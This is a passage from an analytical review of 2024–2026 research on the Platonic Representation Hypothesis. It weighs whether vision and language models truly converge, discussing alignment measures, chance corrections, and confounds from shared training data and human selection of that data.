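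Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, prove a more general convergence theorem. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that learns to give similar vectors to two views of the same thing, called a positive pair, while an extra training term prevents it from giving everything the same vector. According to the theorem, JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation if each modality recodes the world one-to-one, the solution to the training problem is unique up to rotation, and the positive pairs in every modality link the same states of the world. If the positive pairs link different states, a second theorem limits how much the representations can differ. The limit depends on how much the pairs differ and on how sharply the most important directions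 in the representation stand out from the rest.

On this account, the learners share a set of decisions about which things go together. Balestriero and LeCun tested this with Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each. One text network learned from pairs of captions of the same photograph, another from two altered copies of a single caption, and a third by predicting the next word. Their neighbour overlap with a separately trained image network was 0.062, 0.047 and 0.042, where chance is 0.01. On a much larger scale, a text JEPA with 109 million weights reached 0.184 on the Wikipedia benchmark from 2024, while Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, reached 0.154.

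The larger result needs a qualification, because a captioning system trained on images and text wrote two of the three texts for each image. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced these captions with paraphrases made from text alone, a smaller version of the experiment gave 0.060 instead of 0.107. The Flickr30k comparison is less open to this objection because people wrote all the captions, but people also decided which captions belonged together. Balestriero and LeCun also say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's assumptions exactly.

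In another experiment, they trained one image network to match different frames of the same video clip and another to match different crops of a single frame. DINOv2, the vision model used in the 2024 study, had also learned from crops, and it agreed more with the network trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). The difference is small, but it appeared in every training run. It suggests that two networks trained on the same clips can still differ because engineers gave them different examples of which images to treat as the same. Premise 2 would need a further argument that the world, not the engineer, determines which pairs should match.

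Bangachev and colleagues propose that networks share a table of which objects have which attributes. In their model, a network's vector for an object is a weighted sum of vectors for its attributes, plus noise. The vector for "dog" might combine vectors for "animal", "furry" and "pet". Each network has its own attribute vectors and its own weights. Common words should align better between networks than rare ones, because networks have more data to learn them from. Bangachev and colleagues found this when they compared language models with text-embedding models. The noise also appeared to shrink with the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error does. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore be inaccuracy that more data would reduce.

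The model also explains how two networks could have similar near neighbours but different overall structures. If the noise is small and the attribute vectors are nearly at right angles, an object's nearest neighbours are roughly the objects that share the most attributes with it. Two networks that represent the same attributes will then give an object similar neighbours. But one may give a large weight to "animal" and the other to "pet", which changes the distances throughout the table.

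A table of attributes comes closest of these proposals to a conceptual scheme, because it records which categories apply to which things. But Bangachev and colleagues assume that all networks share a single list of attributes, which a scheme relativist would dispute. Their evidence is that attribute-like features, extracted with a separate tool called a sparse autoencoder, typically align better across networks than the original vectors do. The features could align better even if the networks' lists only partly overlapped.

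*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) arranges criteria for alignment in a lattice, an ordered structure. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom. Networks can meet the lower criterion without meeting the top one, as the two models of dogs, boats and trains did.

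## Does the convergence survive stricter measurement?

Four studies from 2026 tested whether networks meet stricter criteria than the neighbour overlap used in 2024. They reached different conclusions, even though three of them measured mostly the same models. Those three reused the 2024 study's captioned Wikipedia pictures and its families of language models, which date from 2022 and 2023. Only Koepke and colleagues tested many newer models.

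### Chance agreement in wide and deep networks

CKA, which compares two whole similarity tables, can be high even for networks whose representations are unrelated. The diagonal of each table records how similar each input is to itself, and these values are large in every network. If a network's vectors have thousands of components, the vectors of unrelated inputs also tend to be nearly at right angles after centring, so the rest of the table is close to zero. Two such tables give a high CKA even if all they share is that each input resembles itself.

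This effect grows with the number of directions the inputs spread over. If n inputs spread evenly over p directions in both networks, the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs is p/(n − 1), according to a formula from Shi and colleagues. With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.1 for 100 directions and about 0.5 for 500. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, so their CKA can rise with size even if their representations have no more in common than those of small models.

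In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated networks with random weights. CKA rose as the vectors got longer, although neither network had learned anything. They also proved that when two networks do share something, measured CKA approaches 1 as the vectors get longer and the number of inputs stays fixed, even if the true similarity is small.

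Deep networks have a further advantage, though depth alone probably adds little, because the 2024 study reported the best score over all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers offer 768 pairs, while two with 40 and 80 offer 3,200, and the highest of 3,200 partly random scores will usually beat the highest of 768. Gröger and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gain from picking the best pair. That limit grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, so it is about 10% higher for 3,200 pairs than for 768. But deep networks also tend to have long vectors, so their best score is picked from more pairs whose chance scores are already high.

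### The shuffling correction

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure with a known maximum. One shuffles the captions at random, so that picture 3 might now go with caption 870. Each network's own table keeps its structure, but the correspondence between the tables has gone, so any remaining similarity is due to chance. One repeats this several hundred times and finds the threshold t that only about 5% of the scores exceed. If the real score is s, the corrected score is

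(s − t) / (1 − t)

or 0 if s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. If s is the best score over all pairs of layers, one also has to take the best score over all pairs after each shuffle. The threshold then includes the advantage of choosing among many layers.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models, matching each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models. They then calculated each measure's correlation with the language models' capability. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 before the correction to 0.45 after it. For a version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal, it fell from 0.65 to −0.01. For neighbour overlap, it barely changed with k = 10, from 0.85 to 0.84, and stayed at 0.79 with k = 100.

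All 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the correction casts doubt on the rise in whole-table similarity but not on the similarity itself. That doubt is limited, because the correlation was 0.45 rather than zero and the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships" and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical similarity tables must also have identical neighbours. They tested a version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby items, and after correction it showed no alignment. On their account, networks are converging on which items are near one another but not on how near they are.

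### What counts as a near neighbour

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, which Koepke and colleagues argue is too broad to count as local. In a small, varied collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may resemble it only loosely because nothing closer is available. Two networks could then share neighbours just because both place cars near cars. In a much larger collection, a car picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model might be cars photographed from the same angle, while its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model might be captions about the same make of car. Both groupings are reasonable, but they contain different items.

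Koepke and colleagues tested this with the vision model DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with 3 billion weights. They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries and looked for each one's neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned images from the web dataset LAION.

Overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. The overlap in the largest collection, which has 15 million items, is still far above chance, but Koepke and colleagues point out that two identical representations would have the same neighbours at every scale. The matches they inspected in the larger collections were mostly near-duplicates, such as two copies of a picture cropped a few pixels apart.

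Overlap remained stable when k was 1% of the collection. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, so the networks' very broad neighbourhoods are fairly similar. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models also kept much of their overlap at small k, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Enlarging the collection therefore does not by itself destroy overlap.

Shi and colleagues reply that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours in a large collection lie much closer to the query than ten in a small one. They measured overlap at k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO. Each doubling of the set cut the overlap by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between two language models that differed only in their random seed. Chance overlap would have halved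 with each doubling. When k was the same fraction of the set, the scores for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%.

The two groups agree about the facts. The networks did not change, so the drop from 0.135 to 0.008 means that their broad neighbourhoods match to some extent and their close ones hardly match at all. The different rates of decline also show that close neighbourhoods do match between two networks of the same modality.

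The larger collections also changed the trend that the Platonic hypothesis relies on. Stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2 at 1,024 items and k = 10, but this trend disappeared at a million items with the same k. It returned when Koepke and colleagues raised k to 1% of the collection. The evidence that alignment rises with capability is therefore about broad neighbourhoods. This weakens the Aristotelian version too, because Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%.

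Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a language model with a video network and with an audio network, using collections of up to 100,000 items. As the collections grew, overlap again fell at small k but held steady when k was 1% of the collection. Stronger language models aligned only slightly better with the video network and no better with the audio network. Koepke and colleagues suggest that very short audio captions may explain the lack of improvement with audio.

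### Newer language models

If networks are converging, language models released since the 2024 study should align more closely with vision models than older language models do. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models in the original set-up with 1,024 pictures. They fitted a straight line to the alignment and test scores of the models from the 2024 study. They then extended the line and checked how well it predicted the alignment of models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the original group, on at least one test.

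R² measures the accuracy of these predictions. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the newer models' average, and a negative value means that it does worse. R² was 0.30 for HellaSwag, the test of common sense, and 0.49 for a measure of how well models predict Wikipedia text, so the old trend partly continued on these measures. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, because the newer models got better at the tests without becoming correspondingly more aligned.

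The plateau might arise because many recent models receive further training after learning to predict text, for example to follow instructions, but excluding those models did not restore the trend. The vision model might also limit the scores. Koepke and colleagues found the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they did not test newer vision models and newer language models together. The Wikipedia captions might also be too short to support higher scores. The plateau therefore shows that scores on this test have stopped rising, which could be because convergence has stopped or because the test has reached its ceiling.

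### Broad categories and fine order

To separate agreement about categories from agreement within them, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, wrote captions of various lengths for the photographs. The study also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items from closest to furthest apart in each of two networks, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

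When Koepke and colleagues compared vision models with language models, CKA was 83–92% of its value for two vision models, but RSA was only 51–58%. CKA depends mostly on the few main directions along which a network's vectors vary, while RSA depends on the whole ranking of pairwise similarities. This suggests that the networks share a rough layout but differ in finer detail. When they kept only the three strongest directions in each network, RSA was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as they restored the others.

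Networks of the same modality represent fine detail similarly, which suggests that the remaining directions are not just noise. Six language models from several families ranked the items within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the detail inside them differently. Both kinds of network would group dogs together, for example, but might differ on which two dogs are most alike.

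They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, which may only partly overlap with the worlds of other species. A tick's world contains heat gradients, for example, and a bat's contains echoes.

The ImageNet figures support this conclusion less neatly than the larger collections do. Within categories, RSA between vision and language models reached 77–85% of the level for two vision models. Between categories, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The shortfall is therefore proportionally about the same within categories as between them. The models' agreement about categories is substantial but incomplete, and the evidence that their fine structure differs more comes mainly from the collapse of overlap at small k and the experiment with the three strongest directions.

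A method that does not use neighbour lists also found broad agreement. In 2026, Schnaus and colleagues, including Phillip Isola, tried to match COCO pictures with their captions using only the geometry that the vision and language networks share, with no matched examples. Shi and colleagues report that, on average, about 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with 0.06% for CLIP, which had learned from matched pairs. The shared geometry could narrow the search but not find the right caption.

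### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in how many items they cover and in whether they use distances. When one rises with capability and the other does not, either difference could be responsible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* separates these two explanations by adding a measure that covers all items but ignores distances.

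The new measure uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that two networks' trees have in common.

In the earlier example of two dogs, two boats and two trains, the boats lie in the middle in model A and the trains lie in the middle in model B. Each model's tree has five links. Three of them, the same in both trees, join the two photographs of each kind. The other two join different kinds, and the trees share neither of these if the first photograph of each kind lies slightly to the left of the second in both models. Tree overlap is therefore 3/5, or 0.6, while neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 1 and CKA is about 0.02.

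*What Converges* applied the new measure in a set-up like that of Gröger and colleagues, with 204 model pairs and the shuffling correction. Tree overlap generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did, and was significantly above chance for every pair. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods when it is measured by which items belong together rather than by how far apart they are.

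It then tested distances by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that shrinks as the two networks disagree about its length. If the networks' lengths are a and b, after adjustment for overall scale, the weight is

exp(−|log(a/b)| / τ)

A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is about 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and almost zero for τ = 0.01. Neighbour overlap fell to 85.6% of its original value at τ = 1, 39.2% at τ = 0.1 and 5.8% at τ = 0.01. Tree overlap fell to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5% at the same values of τ.

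The weights can only lower scores, so the more important result is that the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter. The same thing happened with 143 pairs of video and text models. But the scores at τ = 1 suggest that two networks' lengths for a shared link typically differ by only 15–20%, and a test with τ = 0.01 gives almost no credit to lengths that differ by that much. The study therefore shows that networks don't converge on precise distances, but their distances may still be roughly similar where they agree about the links.

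Shi and colleagues question how much tree overlap adds to neighbour overlap. They prove that if no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-photograph example, all the shared links were of this kind. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, tested on 2,047 inputs, about 88% of the shared links were. This may explain why *What Converges* found a correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and neighbour overlap.

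The remaining links, which Shi and colleagues call bridges, contain the information that a tree adds. Bridges made up 15–16% of each tree but only about 12% of the shared links, so two networks agreed about a bridge roughly three quarters as often as about a nearest-neighbour link. Agreement on bridges still exceeded chance in at least 93% of the pairs, but the evidence that it rises with model size was inconclusive. For the BLOOMZ family (versions of BLOOM with further training), the correlation with size was 0.57, too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

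### Ordering the criteria

Shi and colleagues try to explain these disagreements by ordering the criteria. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first must also meet the second. From strongest to weakest, two networks may agree on:

- the exact distances between all items
- all distances up to a common scale, which is what a CKA of 1 requires
- the order of all distances, from the closest pair to the furthest
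- each item's ranking of all the others
- each item's list of nearest neighbours

If two networks agree on the order of all distances, they also have the same spanning tree. But two networks can share every neighbour list without sharing a spanning tree, and vice versa.

A defender of global convergence could appeal to the order of distances. Suppose that every distance in network B is the square of the corresponding distance in network A. Both networks then put all distances in the same order, so their neighbour lists and spanning trees match, but their CKA is below 1. Vision and language models might differ only by some stretching of this kind, in which case low CKA would not show that they rank the similarities between things differently.

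Shi and colleagues tested this by trying to convert one network's squared distances into the other's. They first allowed only a change of scale and a constant shift, then any conversion that preserves order. The extra freedom typically removed about 0.1% of the discrepancy or less, so the difference between these vision and language models lies almost entirely in how they order the distances rather than in stretching.

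### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the shuffling correction may have hidden a real rise in CKA. When the reported score is the best over all pairs of layers, the threshold is close to the highest chance level of any pair. The pair with the highest chance level is the one whose vectors spread over the most directions, which may not be the pair where the networks are most alike. The correction can therefore subtract one pair's chance level from another pair's score.

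Suppose a small language model has a best score of 0.30 and a highest chance level of 0.10, which gives a corrected score of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. A larger model has a best score of 0.36, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.20, so its corrected score is 0.16/0.80, or 0.20. Alignment seems to fall with size. But if the chance level at the larger model's best layer is also 0.10, correcting that layer alone gives 0.26/0.90, or 0.29, and alignment rises.

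Shi and colleagues measured the trend in CKA separately in four families of language models. The figures below are average rank correlations between model size and score, so 1 means every larger model scores higher and −1 means every larger model scores lower.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
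| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and the trend remained after correction. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. When Shi and colleagues corrected CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the final one, the trend kept the same direction in all four families. They conclude that the question of global convergence "remains open".

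This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence against the correction is limited. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families had only three sizes each, so even a perfect trend could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also predicted that the correction would weaken the trend in Pythia, and it did not. In LLaMA-1, they tried correcting each pair of layers before choosing the best one, which should avoid subtracting one pair's chance level from another pair's score. They expected this to preserve the trend's direction, but the trend still reversed, to −0.88, so the mismatch between layers can't be the whole explanation.

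The studies also report conflicting results for the version of CKA without the diagonal, whose average chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Shi and colleagues found that correction changed its trend by 0.06 or less in every family, whereas Gröger and colleagues found that correction reduced it from 0.65 to −0.01. The figures are not directly comparable, because Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families and ranked models by capability, while Shi and colleagues looked at size within each family. Even so, correction should not remove the whole trend in one analysis and barely change it in the other, because this measure needs little correction.

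Another result also affects neighbour overlap. Before comparing networks, the 2024 study cut off extreme values in the vectors and then scaled every vector to length 1. When Shi and colleagues did the scaling without the cut-off, the trends at the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but the case for convergence rests mainly on neighbour overlap. If such a small change in preparation can reverse its trend, the agreement among several studies that prepared their data in the same way is weaker evidence than it looks.

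### The evidence on each criterion

The verdicts below are about whether vision and language models become more alike on each criterion as they grow larger or more capable, not whether they agree more than expected by chance.

| Criterion | What agreement means | Is convergence supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour overlap, with k about 1% of the set | The networks place the same broad group of items around each item | Supported for the older models, but it levels off for newer ones on reasoning tests and may depend on how researchers prepare the vectors |
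| Neighbour overlap, with k = 10 in a set of a million or more | The networks pick the same few closest items out of very many | Unsupported: overlap is tiny and does not rise with language-model strength |
| Spanning-tree overlap | The same links join all the items into one whole | Contested: it rises with model size, but about 88% of the shared links are nearest-neighbour links |
| Order of all distances (RSA) | The networks rank all pairs of items from closest to furthest in the same way | Unsupported: vision and language models reach little more than half the level of two vision models |
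| CKA | The whole similarity tables have the same pattern, apart from overall scale | Contested: the trend depends on the layers, the correction and the family of models |
| Close match of distances | Linked items are almost equally far apart in both networks, apart from overall scale | Unsupported: the trend flattens as the test becomes stricter |

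## How much of the agreement comes from shared training data?

Some agreement between vision and language models survives the stricter tests, and models of the same modality agree much more closely. According to Premise 2, the structure of the world best explains this agreement. But two networks could also agree because they learned from the same files, or from different files that similar people made for similar reasons.

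### What two models can have in common

Suppose two networks both place dogs close to sofas. They might share any of four things that would produce this result.

| What they share | Why both would place dogs near sofas | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The same items | Both learned from the same pictures of dogs on sofas | Train them on separate sets of pictures |
| The same human source | People often photograph their pets at home and post the results | Train them on images that do not come from people photographing their own lives |
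| Each other's outputs | One learned from descriptions that the other wrote | Keep model-made data out of the training set |
| The same world | Dogs really do spend a lot of time on sofas | Impossible, except in a simulated world |

Agreement between models supports the argument from convergence only to the extent that it comes from the shared world. Other causes, such as shared training data, can contribute at the same time, since a photograph of a dog on a sofa depends on the person who took it as well as on the dog and the sofa. It is therefore useful to measure how much agreement remains after an experimenter removes one of these other causes.

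Human selection can produce agreement even if every recording is perfectly accurate. Divide a year in a seaside town into 1,000 moments. A dog is in view in 100 of them, a beach in 200, and both in 20. Dogs and beaches then occur together exactly as often as chance predicts, because 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so their PMI is 0. Now suppose that people photograph every moment with a dog on a beach but only one in ten of the others. They end up with 118 photographs, of which 20 show both, 8 only a dog, 18 only a beach, and 72 neither. In the photographs, the PMI of dogs and beaches is

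log[(20/118) / ((28/118) × (38/118))] = 0.80

If people choose what to write about in the same way, a model trained on their diaries will learn the same PMI. The image model and the text model will both associate dogs with beaches, although neither was trained on the other's data and dogs and beaches are unrelated in the town itself. The effect depends on people liking the combination. If they photographed dogs five times as often as other things and beaches twice as often, with no extra preference for dogs on beaches, the PMI would stay at 0.

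### Varying the overlap

Large models are trained on many of the same documents. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, point out that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia.

To measure the effect of shared training data, Li and colleagues trained pairs of small networks with identical designs and varied how much of their training data overlapped, from none to all of it. They used image classifiers, language models and an autoencoder, which learns to compress images and rebuild them. In the image experiments, both networks in a pair learned the same classes, and only the share of identical photographs varied. For each training set, they trained ten pairs of image networks or six pairs of language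 models and compared them using CKA.

CKA rose steadily with overlap in training data for all the networks except some of the autoencoders. It rose both on test items that resembled the training data and on unfamiliar ones, such as photographs of house numbers for networks trained on animals and vehicles. The rise matters more than the score itself, because CKA can be high without any learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 with one another, while trained ones scored only 0.612.

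Since the designs stayed the same and only the overlap changed, the experiment is good evidence that shared items cause similarity in small networks. But even the pairs with no items in common used photographs from the same collection, with the same list of classes, so the experiment varied the items but not their human source. Li and colleagues expected some similarity without overlap, because earlier work had found that networks trained on entirely separate sets of faces represented faces in similar ways.

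Training two models on separate items may not be enough to make them independent. Two polls of 100 residents of the same town may disagree a good deal, but two polls of 100,000 residents will give nearly the same result, even if nobody answers both, because each comes close to the opinion of that town. Similarly, two networks that learn from ever larger samples of what people put online should become more alike even if the samples don't overlap. This would explain a rise in alignment with scale without any appeal to the world beyond the sample. It also fits Bangachev and colleagues' finding that disagreement between models shrinks for common words in the way sampling error does.

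### Same images, different labels

Li and colleagues also varied what the networks had to learn. They made a dataset of simple images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and gave both networks in a pair the same images but varied how much their labels overlapped. At the lowest level of overlap, one network sorted the images by shape and the other by digit. At the middle level, each sorted by two properties, one of which they shared. At the highest, both sorted by shape, digit and colour together.

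CKA rose with the overlap in labels even though the images never changed. Two networks trained on the same images can differ because people trained them to sort those images differently. This is a problem for premise 2, because the pairs with the least similar representations still shared the same world and the same items.

The number of classes the networks had to learn might also explain the result, since it rose from 8 or 10 at the lowest level to 800 at the highest. The multitask scaling hypothesis predicts that networks will become more alike as they have more to learn, whether or not their tasks overlap. This experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of overlap.

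Li and colleagues compared the set-ups by calculating the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how well the level of overlap predicts the CKA score. It was 0.360 when the networks shared items, 0.566 when they shared labels, and 0.747 in a third set-up, where they shared some of their classes along with the pictures in them. These figures do not show that labels matter more than data, because mutual information does not measure how much the score rises with overlap. The figure for labels also comes from one network design and one artificial dataset.

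The third set-up also had exceptions. On the two image collections with the most classes, networks that shared fewer classes were more alike when the test pictures resembled the training pictures. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because networks that shared more classes spread their vectors more widely, which made the differences between them larger. Their experiments were also small, and they caution against applying the results to today's commercial models.

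### Related words and synonyms

Another way to look for the influence of the data is to check which words a model represents as similar. A model that has mostly learned which words people use together should place "doctor" close to "hospital", while one that has learned what the words stand for should place "doctor" at least as close to "physician".

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) tested this in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, a study of whether one language model's internal states can influence another's output. The test used 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of near-synonyms, with no obvious resemblance in spelling, and compared their similarity inside each of four models with the similarity of randomly chosen pairs.

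| Model | Related words closer than random pairs? | Synonyms closer than random pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | At all five tested layers | At all tested layers |
| Qwen2-0.5B | At all five tested layers | Only at the last layer |
| FLAN-T5-base | Only at the first and last layers | Not at the middle layers, but yes at the last |
| Phi-3-mini | Narrowly missed significance at most layers | No, and at some layers they were further apart |

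At one layer of Phi-3-mini, the synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689, lower than the 0.805 for random pairs. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that in three of the four models the grouping probably reflects which topics occur together in the training texts. Untrained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 did not group the related words, so the grouping came from learning.

This is suggestive, but a test with only 12 pairs can easily miss a real effect. The exception is the largest of the four models, so larger models may be better at recognising synonyms. The finding is consistent with the proof by Huh and colleagues, which predicts that networks learn co-occurrence, but it counts against the assumption they use to connect co-occurrence in text to co-occurrence in the world, because two words for one thing are not a one-to-one recording of it. "Doctor" and "physician" refer to the same people but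 differ in how often they are used and which words appear around them.

### Learning from another model

Networks can also become alike because one learns from the other. In distillation, engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used their own measure to quantify how much this changes the student.

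Their measure concerns the directions from one item to another. They first reduce both networks' vectors to the same number of entries and even out their spread. They then use one set of matched items to find the single rotation that brings the two networks closest together. Finally, on new items, they take the arrow from item i to item j in each network and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

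cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

Here a and b are the two networks' vectors after the rotation. A score of 1 means the step from "dog" to "cat", for example, points the same way in both networks, and 0 means the two steps are at right angles.

Shang and colleagues took a vision model trained on labelled photographs and trained it for ten rounds to imitate the image-and-caption model CLIP. Agreement between the two models on directions in the deeper layers rose from 0.48 to 0.74 when the vision model learned to copy CLIP's similarities between images, and to 0.62 when it learned to copy CLIP's vectors. Agreement between separately trained vision models averaged 0.45.

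Agreement unsurprisingly rises when a student model learns directly from a teacher's similarities. Learning from text or pictures that another model has produced is much less direct, but Balestriero and LeCun's caption experiment suggests that it can raise agreement too. Their text network agreed more with an image network when a captioning system had written some of its texts. Part of that gain may come from richer descriptions, but the captioning system that wrote them had itself learned from pictures.

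Model-generated data probably explains little of the 2024 result, because the language models in that study date from 2022 and 2023, when models had generated much less of the web. It is a bigger concern for newer models. But their agreement with vision models has levelled off on Koepke and colleagues' test, so if newer models are becoming alike by learning from one another, that test does not show it.

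### How independent are images and text?

The natural defence of premise 2 is that vision and language models share almost no training items, so their agreement can't come from shared items. Shang and colleagues make this point about their own results. They compared 25 vision models and 19 language models on photographs and captions from Flickr30k. The average agreement on directions between a vision model and a language model was 0.31, while untrained networks scored close to zero.

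One of their comparisons supports the defence well. CLIP learned from captions on the web and DINO from images alone, so CLIP shares more of its source with a language model. Yet on this measure, large versions of CLIP and DINO agreed almost equally with Llama3-8B, at 0.311 and 0.306. Captions did make a difference on neighbour overlap, where Huh and colleagues found CLIP closer to language models than other vision models were. Shang and colleagues also found that the choice of training images made little difference between vision models with the same training goal.

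On average, two language models scored 0.73, two vision models 0.45, and a vision and a language model 0.31. The scores are highest for the language models, which draw on the same web pages, and lowest for the mixed pairs, which have the least data in common, as one would expect if shared data mattered. But the ranking would be the same if taking the same kind of input made networks alike, so the averages don't show how much of the agreement comes from shared data.

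Shang and colleagues concede that "complete independence of training data is unattainable" for today's large models. They call models "independently trained" if they differ in design, training goal and selection of data, even if they have some data in common. As further evidence that shared data does not fully explain the agreement, they cite pairs of models with very different training sets, such as a large CLIP model trained on captioned web images and a smaller model trained on ImageNet, a pair that scored 0.38. They still consider it an open problem to separate the effect of shared data from that of shared structure in the world.

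The defence rules out shared items as the explanation, but not a shared human source. A person who takes a photograph in a park usually points the camera at the dog rather than the gravel, and the person who writes the caption usually makes the same choice. A vision model trained on many such photographs and a language model trained on many such descriptions will both learn a lot about dogs and what surrounds them, and little about gravel. The ImageNet example has the same weakness, since people also took those photographs and put them online.

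Human choices also enter the test itself. When Shang and colleagues repeated their comparison for whole concepts, the agreement between vision and language models rose from 0.31 to 0.49. A vision model's vector for a concept was the average over the images in one ImageNet category. They attribute the rise to this averaging, which removes incidental details such as background and pose. But people had already decided which images belonged together, so the vision model received its categories from the same people whose words the language model had learned. The higher score shows that the two models arrange human categories in similar ways, but not that they would have arrived at those categories without help.

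Even the format of a photograph depends partly on human biology, because digital cameras record red, green and blue to suit the three kinds of colour receptor in the human eye. Two mixtures of light that differ physically but look the same to people will come out nearly the same in a photograph. In their colour study, Huh and colleagues found that pixels and colour words matched a colour space based on human vision, and part of the reason may be that engineers designed cameras around human vision too.

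### Human conditions on Earth

Ramidi and Scharp explain alignment by a chain that runs from the world through human experience to texts and pictures. They quote the philosopher Anders Søgaard's example of someone who describes a hike using the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping". These words end up close together in a language model because the things they name go together in human experience. Pictures of hikes would show the same things together.

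A defender of premise 2 can accept nearly all of this, because the chain starts in the world. The dispute is about how much the middle link adds. Ramidi and Scharp argue that it adds a lot, using John Locke's experiment with water as one example. Put one hand in warm water and the other in cold, then put both into water at room temperature. The same water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. So the everyday words "hot" and "cold" describe how water affects a person as much as they describe the water. People in every language community have bodies that react this way, so models trained on texts from anywhere would learn similar relations among the words for heat, cold and comfort. The agreement would be real, but a learner with a different body might not share it.

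The structure that models' representations share may belong to meaning in general, or to the biological, environmental and cultural conditions under which people produce data on Earth. It is hard to tell which from current comparisons, because people produced practically all the data.

Adding more kinds of data only partly reduces human influence on what models learn, because people also build telescopes, microscopes and medical scanners, choose what to point them at, and set their resolution according to what they want to see. A model trained on data from all of these would learn far more than one trained on holiday photographs, but only about the world as human instruments record it.

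The categories "dog", "sofa" and "mountain" are useful to creatures between one and two metres tall who live for decades. A learner whose data tracked individual molecules or whole galaxies might have little use for any of them. Models that agree about dogs and sofas may all describe the world accurately at human scale, but their agreement is little evidence of which categories a learner with data at another scale would use.

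Human selection of the training data does not make the patterns in it a human invention. People choose what to photograph and how often, but the world largely determines what the camera records. Choosing to photograph dogs and wolves, for example, does not make them look alike. The objection that the patterns come from human choices is therefore strongest against claims about which things go together, such as dogs and beaches, and weaker against claims about which things look alike, such as dogs and wolves.

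### Images that people did not choose

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) varied the human source of the training data, although they compared networks with human brains instead of with one another. They trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels, and separately varied the size of the network, the amount of training and the kind of image.

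Raugel and colleagues compared a network with the brain by showing the same everyday photographs to both. Brain scanners recorded the activity of eight people in one dataset and four in another. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from the network's vectors, and correlated its predictions with the recorded activity for photographs they had not used in the fitting. This is a looser test than comparing similarity tables, because the formula can give more weight to whichever parts of the network match the brain.

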